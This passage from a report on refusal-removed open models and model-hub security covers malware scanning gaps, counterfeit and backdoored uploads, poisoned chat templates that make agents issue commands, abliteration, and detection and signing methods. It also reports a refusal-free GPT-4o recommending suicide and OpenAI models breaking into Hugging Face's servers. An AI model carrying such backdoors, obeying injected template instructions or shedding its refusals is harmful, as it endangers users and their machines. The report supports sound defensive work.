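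There is even less evidence about sycophancy. The edited Llama-3 8B partly went along with the user's false belief about UFOs, but the edited Llama-3 70B rejected the claim that the Earth is flat.

Removing refusals can also make some of a model's statements more accurate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it detected anything unusual. Suppressing refusal helped all five models distinguish these cases from ones where no concept had been activated. The best improvements ranged from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points, though one model hardly improved when the concept was activated more weakly. Suppressing a random direction mostly didn't help. Perhaps chat training teaches models to deny having noticed anything, and the edit weakens that habit. The researchers used the mildest edit that got past at least 30% of refusals,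 so a typical community version, which removes far more refusals, might not show the same benefit.

Training a model not to refuse may also change its behaviour in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained, for internal tests, to be helpful without refusing. The model recommended suicide to users unprompted, which the researchers considered a likely side effect of that training. Further training on harmless text written by people made the behaviour worse. The case is a reason for caution about "uncensored" models made by fine-tuning, but it is weaker evidence about abliteration, which involves no such training.

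## What do model hubs check, and what do downloads and likes show?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malicious code, but it does not test how a model behaves or whether its description is true. A scan would not reveal a backdoor in the weights or a loss of mathematical ability. The other signals on a model's page are its download count, likes and account name, and attackers have found ways to exploit all three.

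### What Hugging Face scans

The scans on Hugging Face run each time an uploader adds or changes a file. Hugging Face describes three of its own, and the security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply one each.

| Scanner | What it looks for | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Known malware | Anyone, as a badge next to the file |
| Picklescan | Suspicious functions named in pickle files | Anyone, as a list next to the file |
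| Guardian, from Protect AI | Attacks hidden in pickle and some other model formats | Anyone, as a report on the site |
| JFrog's scanner | Code in model files that could do harm | Anyone, as a report on the site |
| TruffleHog | Passwords and access keys left in files | The uploader, by email |

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every file goes through a malware scanner, but the virus scan skips files over 2 gigabytes. The virus scanner, ClamAV, looks for patterns taken from previously analysed malware, so it can easily miss new malware.

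ClamAV also doesn't cover attacks that use pickle, so Hugging Face added a separate scan for them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the scan reads a pickle's instructions without running them, lists the functions they name and highlights any that look suspicious. The company updates its lists of safe and unsafe functions as best it can, and does not audit Python packages. It warns that the scan is not foolproof: "It is your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". The page still describes safetensors as an experiment, so parts of it are years old.

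The partners' scanners go further. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code could do to try to raise fewer false alarms. This may let more borderline code through. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI says that its scanner, Guardian, also uses reports from outside researchers who earn bounties for finding flaws.

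Protect AI began scanning the site in October 2024. Its own progress report, *4M Models Scanned*, announces four new types of detection, including one for malicious archive files. The four million figure doesn't show how many malicious models the company missed.

Hugging Face's TruffleHog scan mainly protects uploaders. When the scan finds a password or key, it checks whether it works, and Hugging Face emails the account holder if it does. People who download the model learn nothing from this scan.

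### What a badge or a warning means

Files that pass the malware scan get an "ok" badge, and files that fail get an "infected" badge. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have hit an error, so a missing badge is not evidence that the file is safe.

Hugging Face says a scan can take up to a few minutes, but it may sometimes take much longer. On 30 March, halaali198 (2026) reported a fake Qwen2 model that had been on the site for three days, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. Every scanner either showed "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. The repository had no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that gave an attacker control of the user's computer, and it had been downloaded 108 times.

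If a scanner marks even one file as unsafe, a warning appears on the repository, but it does not necessarily block downloads of the file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a repository that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but left public. When Ali loaded its pickle files in a controlled test, they read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Visitors to the website can see such a warning, but a program that fetches a model by name may never show it to its user.

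Uploaders can also clear a warning by deleting the suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. This is reasonable after an honest mistake, but it means a repository that appears safe today may have had unsafe files last week. Hugging Face does not mention on its scanning pages whether it notifies people who have already downloaded a bad file.

Hugging Face usually removes malicious uploads later, after a person reports them. Outside researchers found and reported the fake Qwen2 model from March, the two damaged pickles from 2025 and the ARTEX agent's repositories. Hugging Face often acts quickly after a report, sometimes on the same day. These cases may be unrepresentative, because security companies publish what they find, while Hugging Face may remove other malicious models without announcing it.

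### What the scans leave out

All five scanners examine a model's files, but none prompts the model and reads its answers. A model that gives false answers after a trigger phrase can therefore pass, and so can a model badly damaged by an edit. The poisoned chat templates that Fogel's team uploaded raised no warning for the same reason.

The scans also don't compare the model card with the weights. An uploader can name the wrong base model, claim that the edit caused no loss of ability, or leave the card almost blank, and the scan results will be the same.

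A clean scan also doesn't establish who uploaded the file. Attackers have had little trouble replacing accounts. For example, the ARTEX agent's account changed names between uploads, according to ThreatRoundup.

Testing every model on the site would be expensive, but a hub could start with the 6,500 or so tagged as having no refusals. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so one machine would need at least 45 days to install them all. Testing would add to this, but a hub could probably still give each one a short maths test and publish the score next to the original model's.

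Such a test would catch severe damage but not most backdoors.

### Ollama and ModelScope

Ollama does not seem to publish a comparable account of what it scans. KIberblick did not have to download the malicious GGUF file left in Ollama's library to identify it. The site compared the file's fingerprint in Ollama's public record with the one in Düzgün's report. (A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the whole contents of a file.)

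Ollama could have made the same comparison automatically. If hubs shared the fingerprints of files they remove, each could block exact copies within minutes. An attacker could get around this by changing a single byte, which produces a different fingerprint.

ModelScope, a Chinese hub, also removed malicious accounts after complaints in the counterfeit Qwen2 case described below. Hugging Face probably publishes more about its checks than most hubs, but custom code can be dangerous on any of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues compared.

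### A fake release with 244,000 downloads

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the malicious repository that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, looked like an official release. The attacker had copied the model card of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The only important difference was an instruction to run a script.

The Hugging Face repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

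The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. A few real people might choose usernames like these, but 657 out of 667 is hard to explain unless a program created the accounts.

The evidence for fake downloads is less direct. The total averages nearly four downloads a second for 18 hours. A popular release from OpenAI might attract that much interest, and HiddenLayer doesn't break down where the downloads came from. But whoever faked hundreds of likes had an obvious reason to fake downloads too. First place on the trending list would then have brought in real visitors, so the fake activity could have led to infections.

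The attacker also exploited the timing of Hugging Face's scans. The script in the repository fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository or triggering a scan that runs only when an uploader changes a file.

Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed an account called anthfu. On 24 April, about two weeks before HiddenLayer found the fake OpenAI model, anthfu had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical script. Five had names that resembled ordinary community models, such as merges and quantized copies. The sixth was called supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2, so the same people also appear to have been trying to reach users of refusal-removed models.

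### The counterfeit Qwen2 models

The second large case of 2026 took the attacker less effort. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts, in a campaign that began in September. The attacker passed them off as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If they let a repository's Python code run, it installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on their hardware. Some versions also let the attacker control the server remotely.

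The most popular of these repositories, qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained no model, so nobody can have found it useful and recommended it. The campaign's total was a little over 32,000, so the other 30 repositories averaged about 120 downloads each. The gap could mean that someone inflated the count for qwen2-tiny, or that automated systems fetched it repeatedly, but the reported figures aren't enough to tell.

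Some people did run the code. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The company warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, and this evidence is consistent with far fewer than 28,412 victims.

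The partner scanners on Hugging Face did not detect the attack, which was in ordinary Python code. They checked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Pluto Security discovered the first wave only because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account.

Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts after complaints, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy from a different account was still available. The attacker had also published a version that could break out of a container, a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine, and take over the server running it.

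### When an account name changes hands

A familiar account name can also mislead, even if the user types it correctly. Programs usually request a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and create a repository with the same model name. A program that still uses the old address will then download the new owner's files without any sign that the owner has changed.

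Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this Model Namespace Reuse. It can affect models that an owner has transferred to another account as well as deleted ones. Existing software already loads the model by name, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to try a new one. Unit 42 reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but says it remains a threat to any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

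The risk applies to refusal-removed models because their uploaders are often anonymous and sometimes disappear. If someone else could register the name of Triangle104, a repackager that has disappeared, scripts and guides that still point to its models could lead users to a stranger's file. There is no evidence that this has happened. A program that requests a specific revision would be safer, since a new owner's files would not match it.

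### What popularity can still show

Despite these cases, a long account history can be reasonable evidence that an account isn't openly distributing malware. An attacker can inflate the download and like counts on one new repository in a day, but publishing hundreds of working models, with users who complain publicly when something breaks, takes years. Somebody could still steal the account, and an honest repackager could still pass on a backdoor that someone else planted.

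Popularity is weaker evidence of quality. The most downloaded of the Google model versions that DreamFast compared was also one of the most badly damaged. People download a model before testing it, and later visitors may treat the download count as a recommendation. The count also includes people who tried the model and deleted it.

A downloader can learn more from the details behind a download or like count than from its size. A day-old repository with hundreds of thousands of downloads is suspicious if its account has published nothing else. A long list of likes from accounts whose names follow the same pattern is also suspicious. A low count doesn't show that a model is safe either, since the fake Qwen2 model from March had only 108 downloads.

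### Which refusal-removed models may stay?

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed may be able to help with all of these even if its maker didn't design it for them. The company therefore has to judge the model's purpose, often mainly from what the uploader wrote about it.

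In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, with the same name minus "for offensive cyber". Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Stokel-Walker also found models from other accounts that were advertised for cyberattacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

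The company may have acted on a complaint about that one model. But if its decisions depend on how uploaders describe their work, an uploader who states a model's purpose plainly risks removal and could avoid that risk by publishing similar weights under a neutral name. This would encourage vague descriptions, making it slightly harder for people to establish what they have downloaded, which is already difficult.

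Critics of hosting argue that it makes dangerous tools too easy to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished product to everyone is different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic" and said open-weight models are now almost as capable as the best closed ones.

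Recent tests give this argument some weight. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. The original model, which anyone can download, already has this ability, but removing refusals makes it available to people who would not have known how to get past them. Anthropic sells closed models and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so both have commercial reasons to stress the danger.

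Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, answers that a model without refusals is not a weapon. He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, responsibility lies with the person who asks the question. Security staff and researchers use such models for legitimate work, which supports his argument against treating them all as malicious, but the argument is weaker as a defense of hosting a model whose makers advertise it for ransomware.

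Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, said he feels "a bit torn".

Much of the disagreement is about how much hosting matters. Heretic has already automated most of the work, so a hosting ban would do little to stop people who have the skill and hardware to use it. A ban would have more effect on the much larger group who only know how to download a file. It is unknown how many of them intend harm, or how many would find the same file elsewhere.

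A ban would also harm ordinary users in a way that has received less attention. Many copies would survive on other platforms. Users would depend more on sites that may scan less, and they would lose the account histories, file lists and public discussions that now help researchers expose malicious uploads. On the other hand, a model's presence on a well-known site can give the false impression that someone has vetted it. A clearer label could reduce that problem without a ban, for example by stating that the hub has checked the files for malware but has not tested the model.

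### Could someone change a model on the hub itself?

A downloader also has to trust that the hub delivers the file the uploader posted. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, which raised the question of whether someone could alter the models hosted there. Hugging Face confirmed the attack that month, saying "This one was different from anything we had handled before", a quote Fadilpašić (2026) used as a headline.

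Hugging Face found no evidence that public models had changed. This is reassuring, but the finding depends on the company's own records, which outsiders can't fully check. The intrusion gives users no particular reason to distrust models they downloaded that month.

Comparing an altered model with the developer's release is less reliable when both files come from the same hub, as they usually do, because an intruder who could change one might be able to change the other. A fingerprint that the developer publishes on a separate website would reveal a change to the release, as would a signature made with a key that the hub does not hold.

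Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which will give it control over these decisions. Stokel-Walker argues that the deal has made the handling of refusal-removed models more urgent. It is unclear whether Nvidia will test models, verify more uploaders or change what it allows on the site. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the selection large, but also a reason to stop attacks that would make customers afraid to download models.

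## What can a downloader verify?

A downloader can use free tools to verify that a model file hasn't changed, that its chat template matches the developer's, and that no extra data follows the weights. No current test can show that the weights are free of backdoors.

### Hashes and pinned revisions

The simplest check is to compare the hashes of two files, usually computed with SHA-256. If the SHA-256 hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

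A downloader can confirm that a file arrived intact by comparing its hash with the one on the hub's page. The hash can also be checked against a list of known malware, and a match is a reason to delete the file. But as KIberblick points out, a hash can't show that a file is harmless. It also can't link a quantized copy to the developer's release.

Pinning a revision keeps out later changes to a repository. KIberblick recommends recording both the revision and the hash, sharing exactly that file within a team, and examining every new version afresh. Pinning preserves whatever the file contained when it was downloaded, so it helps only if someone has checked the contents.

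### Signatures

An attacker who controls the page where a hash appears can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature makes this harder, because the publisher creates it with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The downloader's program recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. Verification fails if even one byte of a listed file has changed. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model does not need to be repackaged.

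Publishers can sign a model with their own keys or use Sigstore, a free signing service. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore confirms a signer's identity through an existing online account and records the identity and signature in a public log. The examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show that the person verifying a model must specify the identity and login provider they expect. Otherwise they would learn only that somebody had signed it.

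Some companies already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, has also adopted the standard.

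Model signing still seems far from universal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques. One of the ten came from Nvidia, so a model may be signed even if its documentation doesn't mention it. No one seems to have counted how many refusal-removed models are signed.

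A valid signature from an anonymous account is weak evidence of safety. An attacker can open an email account, sign a malicious model with it and pass verification. Google (2025) argues for signing "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy", but a community model is trained on a stranger's computer.

If a modifier signed every release with the same identity, even a pseudonymous one, users could tell that a new upload came from the same person or group. A stranger who took over a deleted account name could not produce that signature without also gaining control of the signing identity.

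A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only part of a release, such as the weights, so an attacker can alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the whole release prevents this, but is rare on open hubs.

### From the signed release to the quantized copy

Most people who run models locally use a quantized copy, which the developer's signature does not cover. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe the copy, Q, as the result of a conversion, T:

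Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

A downloader could check a converted model by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. They would need the full-precision model, the recipe that sets each tensor's number format, and the calibration data about which weights matter most. They would also need the metadata, including the vocabulary and template, and the same software and hardware that did the original conversion. Matching hashes would show that the repackager added nothing during the conversion.

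Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded enough information for a stranger to repeat the conversion. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler or processor type, and GGUF has no field for either. By comparison, independent builders can reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

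The result of zero is partly due to a strict rule, since a persistent checker can guess the missing details. For four Qwen models from one repackager, the team reproduced seven of eight files exactly after supplying the right compiler setting and, where necessary, the recipe. Turning off one compiler option also made the tested computers produce the same output, with no measurable loss of quality. Repackagers could therefore make most of their copies checkable with little effort.

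If the repackager signed the finished copy, the signature would show who made it but not whether the conversion was faithful. A downloader can check that by repeating the conversion, but this can't expose a backdoor that quantization activates, because an honest conversion activates it too.

### Comparing the template and the file's length

Poisoned templates are easier to find. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct chat templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories, so a copy whose template matches neither the developer's nor any other common one is worth inspecting. The difference may be innocent, like the outdated template Fafuła found in an abliterated Google model.

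A user who can't read template code can avoid the problem by not using the template in the file. ThreatRoundup recommends giving the program a reviewed template instead. The developer's current template is the natural choice.

A tool can find a program stored after the weights by comparing the file's length with the point where the last tensor ends. Düzgün released gguf-radar, which does this without running the model and can also rebuild a clean file with the weights unchanged. KIberblick has not tested it and suggests reading its code and running it in isolation, since it came out only on 27 November 2026.

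Searching the last few kilobytes for a recognisable program can miss one. One of Mir2k's files had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, and the other contained a compressed copy. A length check can also miss malware. Düzgün cites a 2021 demonstration in which researchers hid malware in the least important bits of the weights, which adds no length. As with appended data, something else would have to extract and run it.

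### Comparing the weights with the official release

Subtracting the official weights from the altered ones, as DreamFast did, can sometimes also show what the change does. The difference for one tensor, ΔW, is a table of numbers that a standard calculation splits into simpler parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the model's internal activity that the edit responds to, u is the direction in which the edit pushes that activity, and σ is the strength of the push. The parts with the largest σ dominate the edit.

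In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the strongest of these directions into lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. They planted five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B and trained some versions to leave less trace in ordinary use. With the best method, a word that identified the backdoor appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

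An auditor would do worse than the researchers, who knew which word to look for. They also found that one kind of concealment defeated comparisons of outputs and internal activity, while another defeated comparisons of weights, so no single method worked against both.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the same directions to monitor the model as it ran. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts in nine setups, with false alarms below 1%. But all nine backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, which a model with refusal removed does anyway, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch insecure code or false answers. When they tried the method without the base model, detection ranged from perfect to almost random.

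Neither team reports testing abliterated models. The removal of refusals would probably appear among the strongest changes in such a model, and an auditor would have to distinguish it from anything the modifier had added.

### Testing where a model came from

Lineage tests estimate whether one model descends from another, so a downloader can use them to check an uploader's claim about the base model. *modelDNA* describes a tool that samples matching positions in two models, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model in about two minutes. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%.

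Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test that doesn't depend on how the uploader has ordered the numbers in a layer. For each block of the network, it multiplies the output weights by the input weights to get a square table, M. Unrelated models share a common pattern along the diagonal of M, so the test subtracts that pattern:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R tables. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

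The test separated related from unrelated models perfectly on two small benchmarks and correctly classified ten public models built like LLaMA-2. It gives the same score when the two models are swapped, so it can't show which model came first.

Quantization weakens some comparisons more than others. *modelDNA* reports a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model. *TokenPrint* (2026) instead compares the words that models favour in response to 250 fixed prompts. Quantized models scored 0.92 against their originals at 8 bits and 0.82 to 0.85 at 4 bits. The 4-bit scores are barely above 0.81, the highest score between two different models.

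A high similarity score also doesn't rule out an extra edit. At 4 bits or fewer, modelDNA can't distinguish a plain quantized copy from a lightly fine-tuned model. One real fine-tune had a similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool labelled it a quantized copy. A backdoored version of Qwen3 still descends from Qwen3, so it should pass as a descendant.

Several things can defeat lineage tests. A model trained from scratch to imitate another's answers shares no weights with it. Heavy retraining can weaken the resemblance, and Casper and colleagues list merges and deliberate disguise among the unsolved problems. *modelDNA* did recover the proportions of one three-model merge to within 0.011, but only after the user had named the likely source models. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) bypassed ten recent schemes for proving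 who owns a model while keeping the altered models useful.

An uploader who exaggerates has less reason to go to such trouble. timdedid gave a small Qwen3 model a name containing "qwen3.8", and a lineage test with Qwen3 in its database would probably have shown the model's real origin.

### What testing the model's answers can show

Behavioural testing is the best check for lost ability. The tester gives the official and altered models the same questions, using the same quantization and template for both. Some of the questions should come from the work the user has in mind.

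Testing answers is much less use against a backdoor. If a trigger appears in a share p of prompts, the chance that n test prompts include it at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a phrase occurs in 1 of 100,000 prompts, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and would need roughly 300,000 for a 95% chance. A tester can't find an arbitrary phrase by brute force either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases.

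Specialists also struggle to find hidden biases in models. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing exercises in which some teams failed to do so after tens of hours of work. In one exercise, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly. A clean result therefore shows that a model behaves well on prompts like those tested, but a trigger may be nothing like them.

### Limiting the damage

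Because a bad model can pass every check, a downloader also needs to limit what the model can do. Running it in an offline virtual machine without passwords or keys imposes most of these limits, and agents should also not be allowed to run commands. ThreatRoundup recommends a disposable virtual machine for agents that need to run them.

These precautions would have stopped most of the known attacks:

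- The pickles that ReversingLabs and Rapid7 found gave an attacker remote control, which requires a network connection.
- The code from the ARTEX agent would have found no passwords to steal and no way to send them.
- The counterfeit Qwen2 models could not have earned their maker cryptocurrency offline.
- timdedid's template needed an agent with permission to use PowerShell.

Mir2k's attack is a harder case because a user might copy the command out of the virtual machine and run it on their ordinary computer. According to ThreatRoundup, the final version of the command searched the user's folders for the largest GGUF file and extracted the program from it. If the model existed only inside the virtual machine, the command would have found nothing harmful to start on the ordinary computer.

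Containment doesn't help when the harm comes from the answer itself. It also conflicts with some uses, since the shopping agent in Fogel's demonstration needed a network connection and a payment card to make purchases. Requiring a person to approve each payment would not have prevented the theft of the card details, because the agent sent them to the researchers before completing the purchase.

### Which check covers which threat

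The table shows what each check can normally reveal or prevent.

| Check | Code at load | Poisoned template | Appended data | Backdoor in weights | False description | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash and pinned revision | Later changes | Later changes | Later changes | Later changes | No | No |
| Signature on every file | Changes after signing | Changes after signing | Changes after signing | Changes after signing | False publisher only | No |
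| Safetensors, with remote code off | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Template and settings comparison | Some cases | Yes | No | No | Some cases | Template faults only |
| File length | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weight comparison | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Lineage test | No | No | No | No | False base model | No |
| Behavioural tests | No | If the trigger comes up | No | If the trigger comes up | Sometimes | Yes |
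| Containment | Limits harm | Limits harm from agents | Limits harm | Limits harm from agents | No | No |

### One file, checked on two dates

Mir2k's models show how the date of a check can affect the result. Mir2k replaced the clean templates on 26 November 2026. Someone who downloaded one copy the day before and another the day after would probably have seen these results.

| Check | Copy from 25 November | Copy from 27 November |
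|---|---|---|
| Hash against the hub's page | Match | Match |
| Template comparison | Nothing suspicious | Added instruction |
| Short test conversation | Normal answers | A command at the start of answers |
| Antivirus scan | No warning | No warning |
| File length | Extra data after the weights | Extra data after the weights |

A user who had pinned the 25 November revision would never have received the malicious template that led people to run the program. But the pinned file already contained the program, so every later download of that revision would have included it. If the user had later found the same command elsewhere, such as in a friend's newer copy of the model, and run it, the command could have extracted the program from the pinned file.

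A signature would not have helped, because Mir2k could have signed both versions and both signatures would have been valid. Both versions would probably have passed a lineage test too, if the weights came from the source the name suggested.

Of the tests in the table, only checking the file's length would have exposed both copies. The new account, with its 12 empty repositories, was another warning. The user should therefore have checked the length and template first, and pinned the revision only if neither showed a problem.

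### Bills of materials and industry guidance

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as its base model and training data. Sharif, in an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that two formats for such lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. Liu and Tsai add that none of the specifications they examined requires a repackager to tie the calibration data to the quantized file made with it.

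An anonymous modifier would fill in such a list themselves, so the list has the same weakness as a model card. Mir2k could have named the base model and quantization type correctly and left out the hidden program. The lists are more useful to an organisation that wants to know what it is running. If it has recorded the hash of every model, it can quickly check whether it has a copy when someone reports a malicious file.

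The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives separate advice to model producers and model users, and describes maturity levels for adopting signatures. A repackager belongs to both groups. This industry guidance has no legal force, and a pseudonymous volunteer has little reason to follow it.

A company can still apply the same methods to community models after downloading them, by checking a model once, signing the approved copy with its own key, and allowing staff to run only copies with that signature. The signature would show that a known colleague had examined the file, which the original uploader's signature could not.
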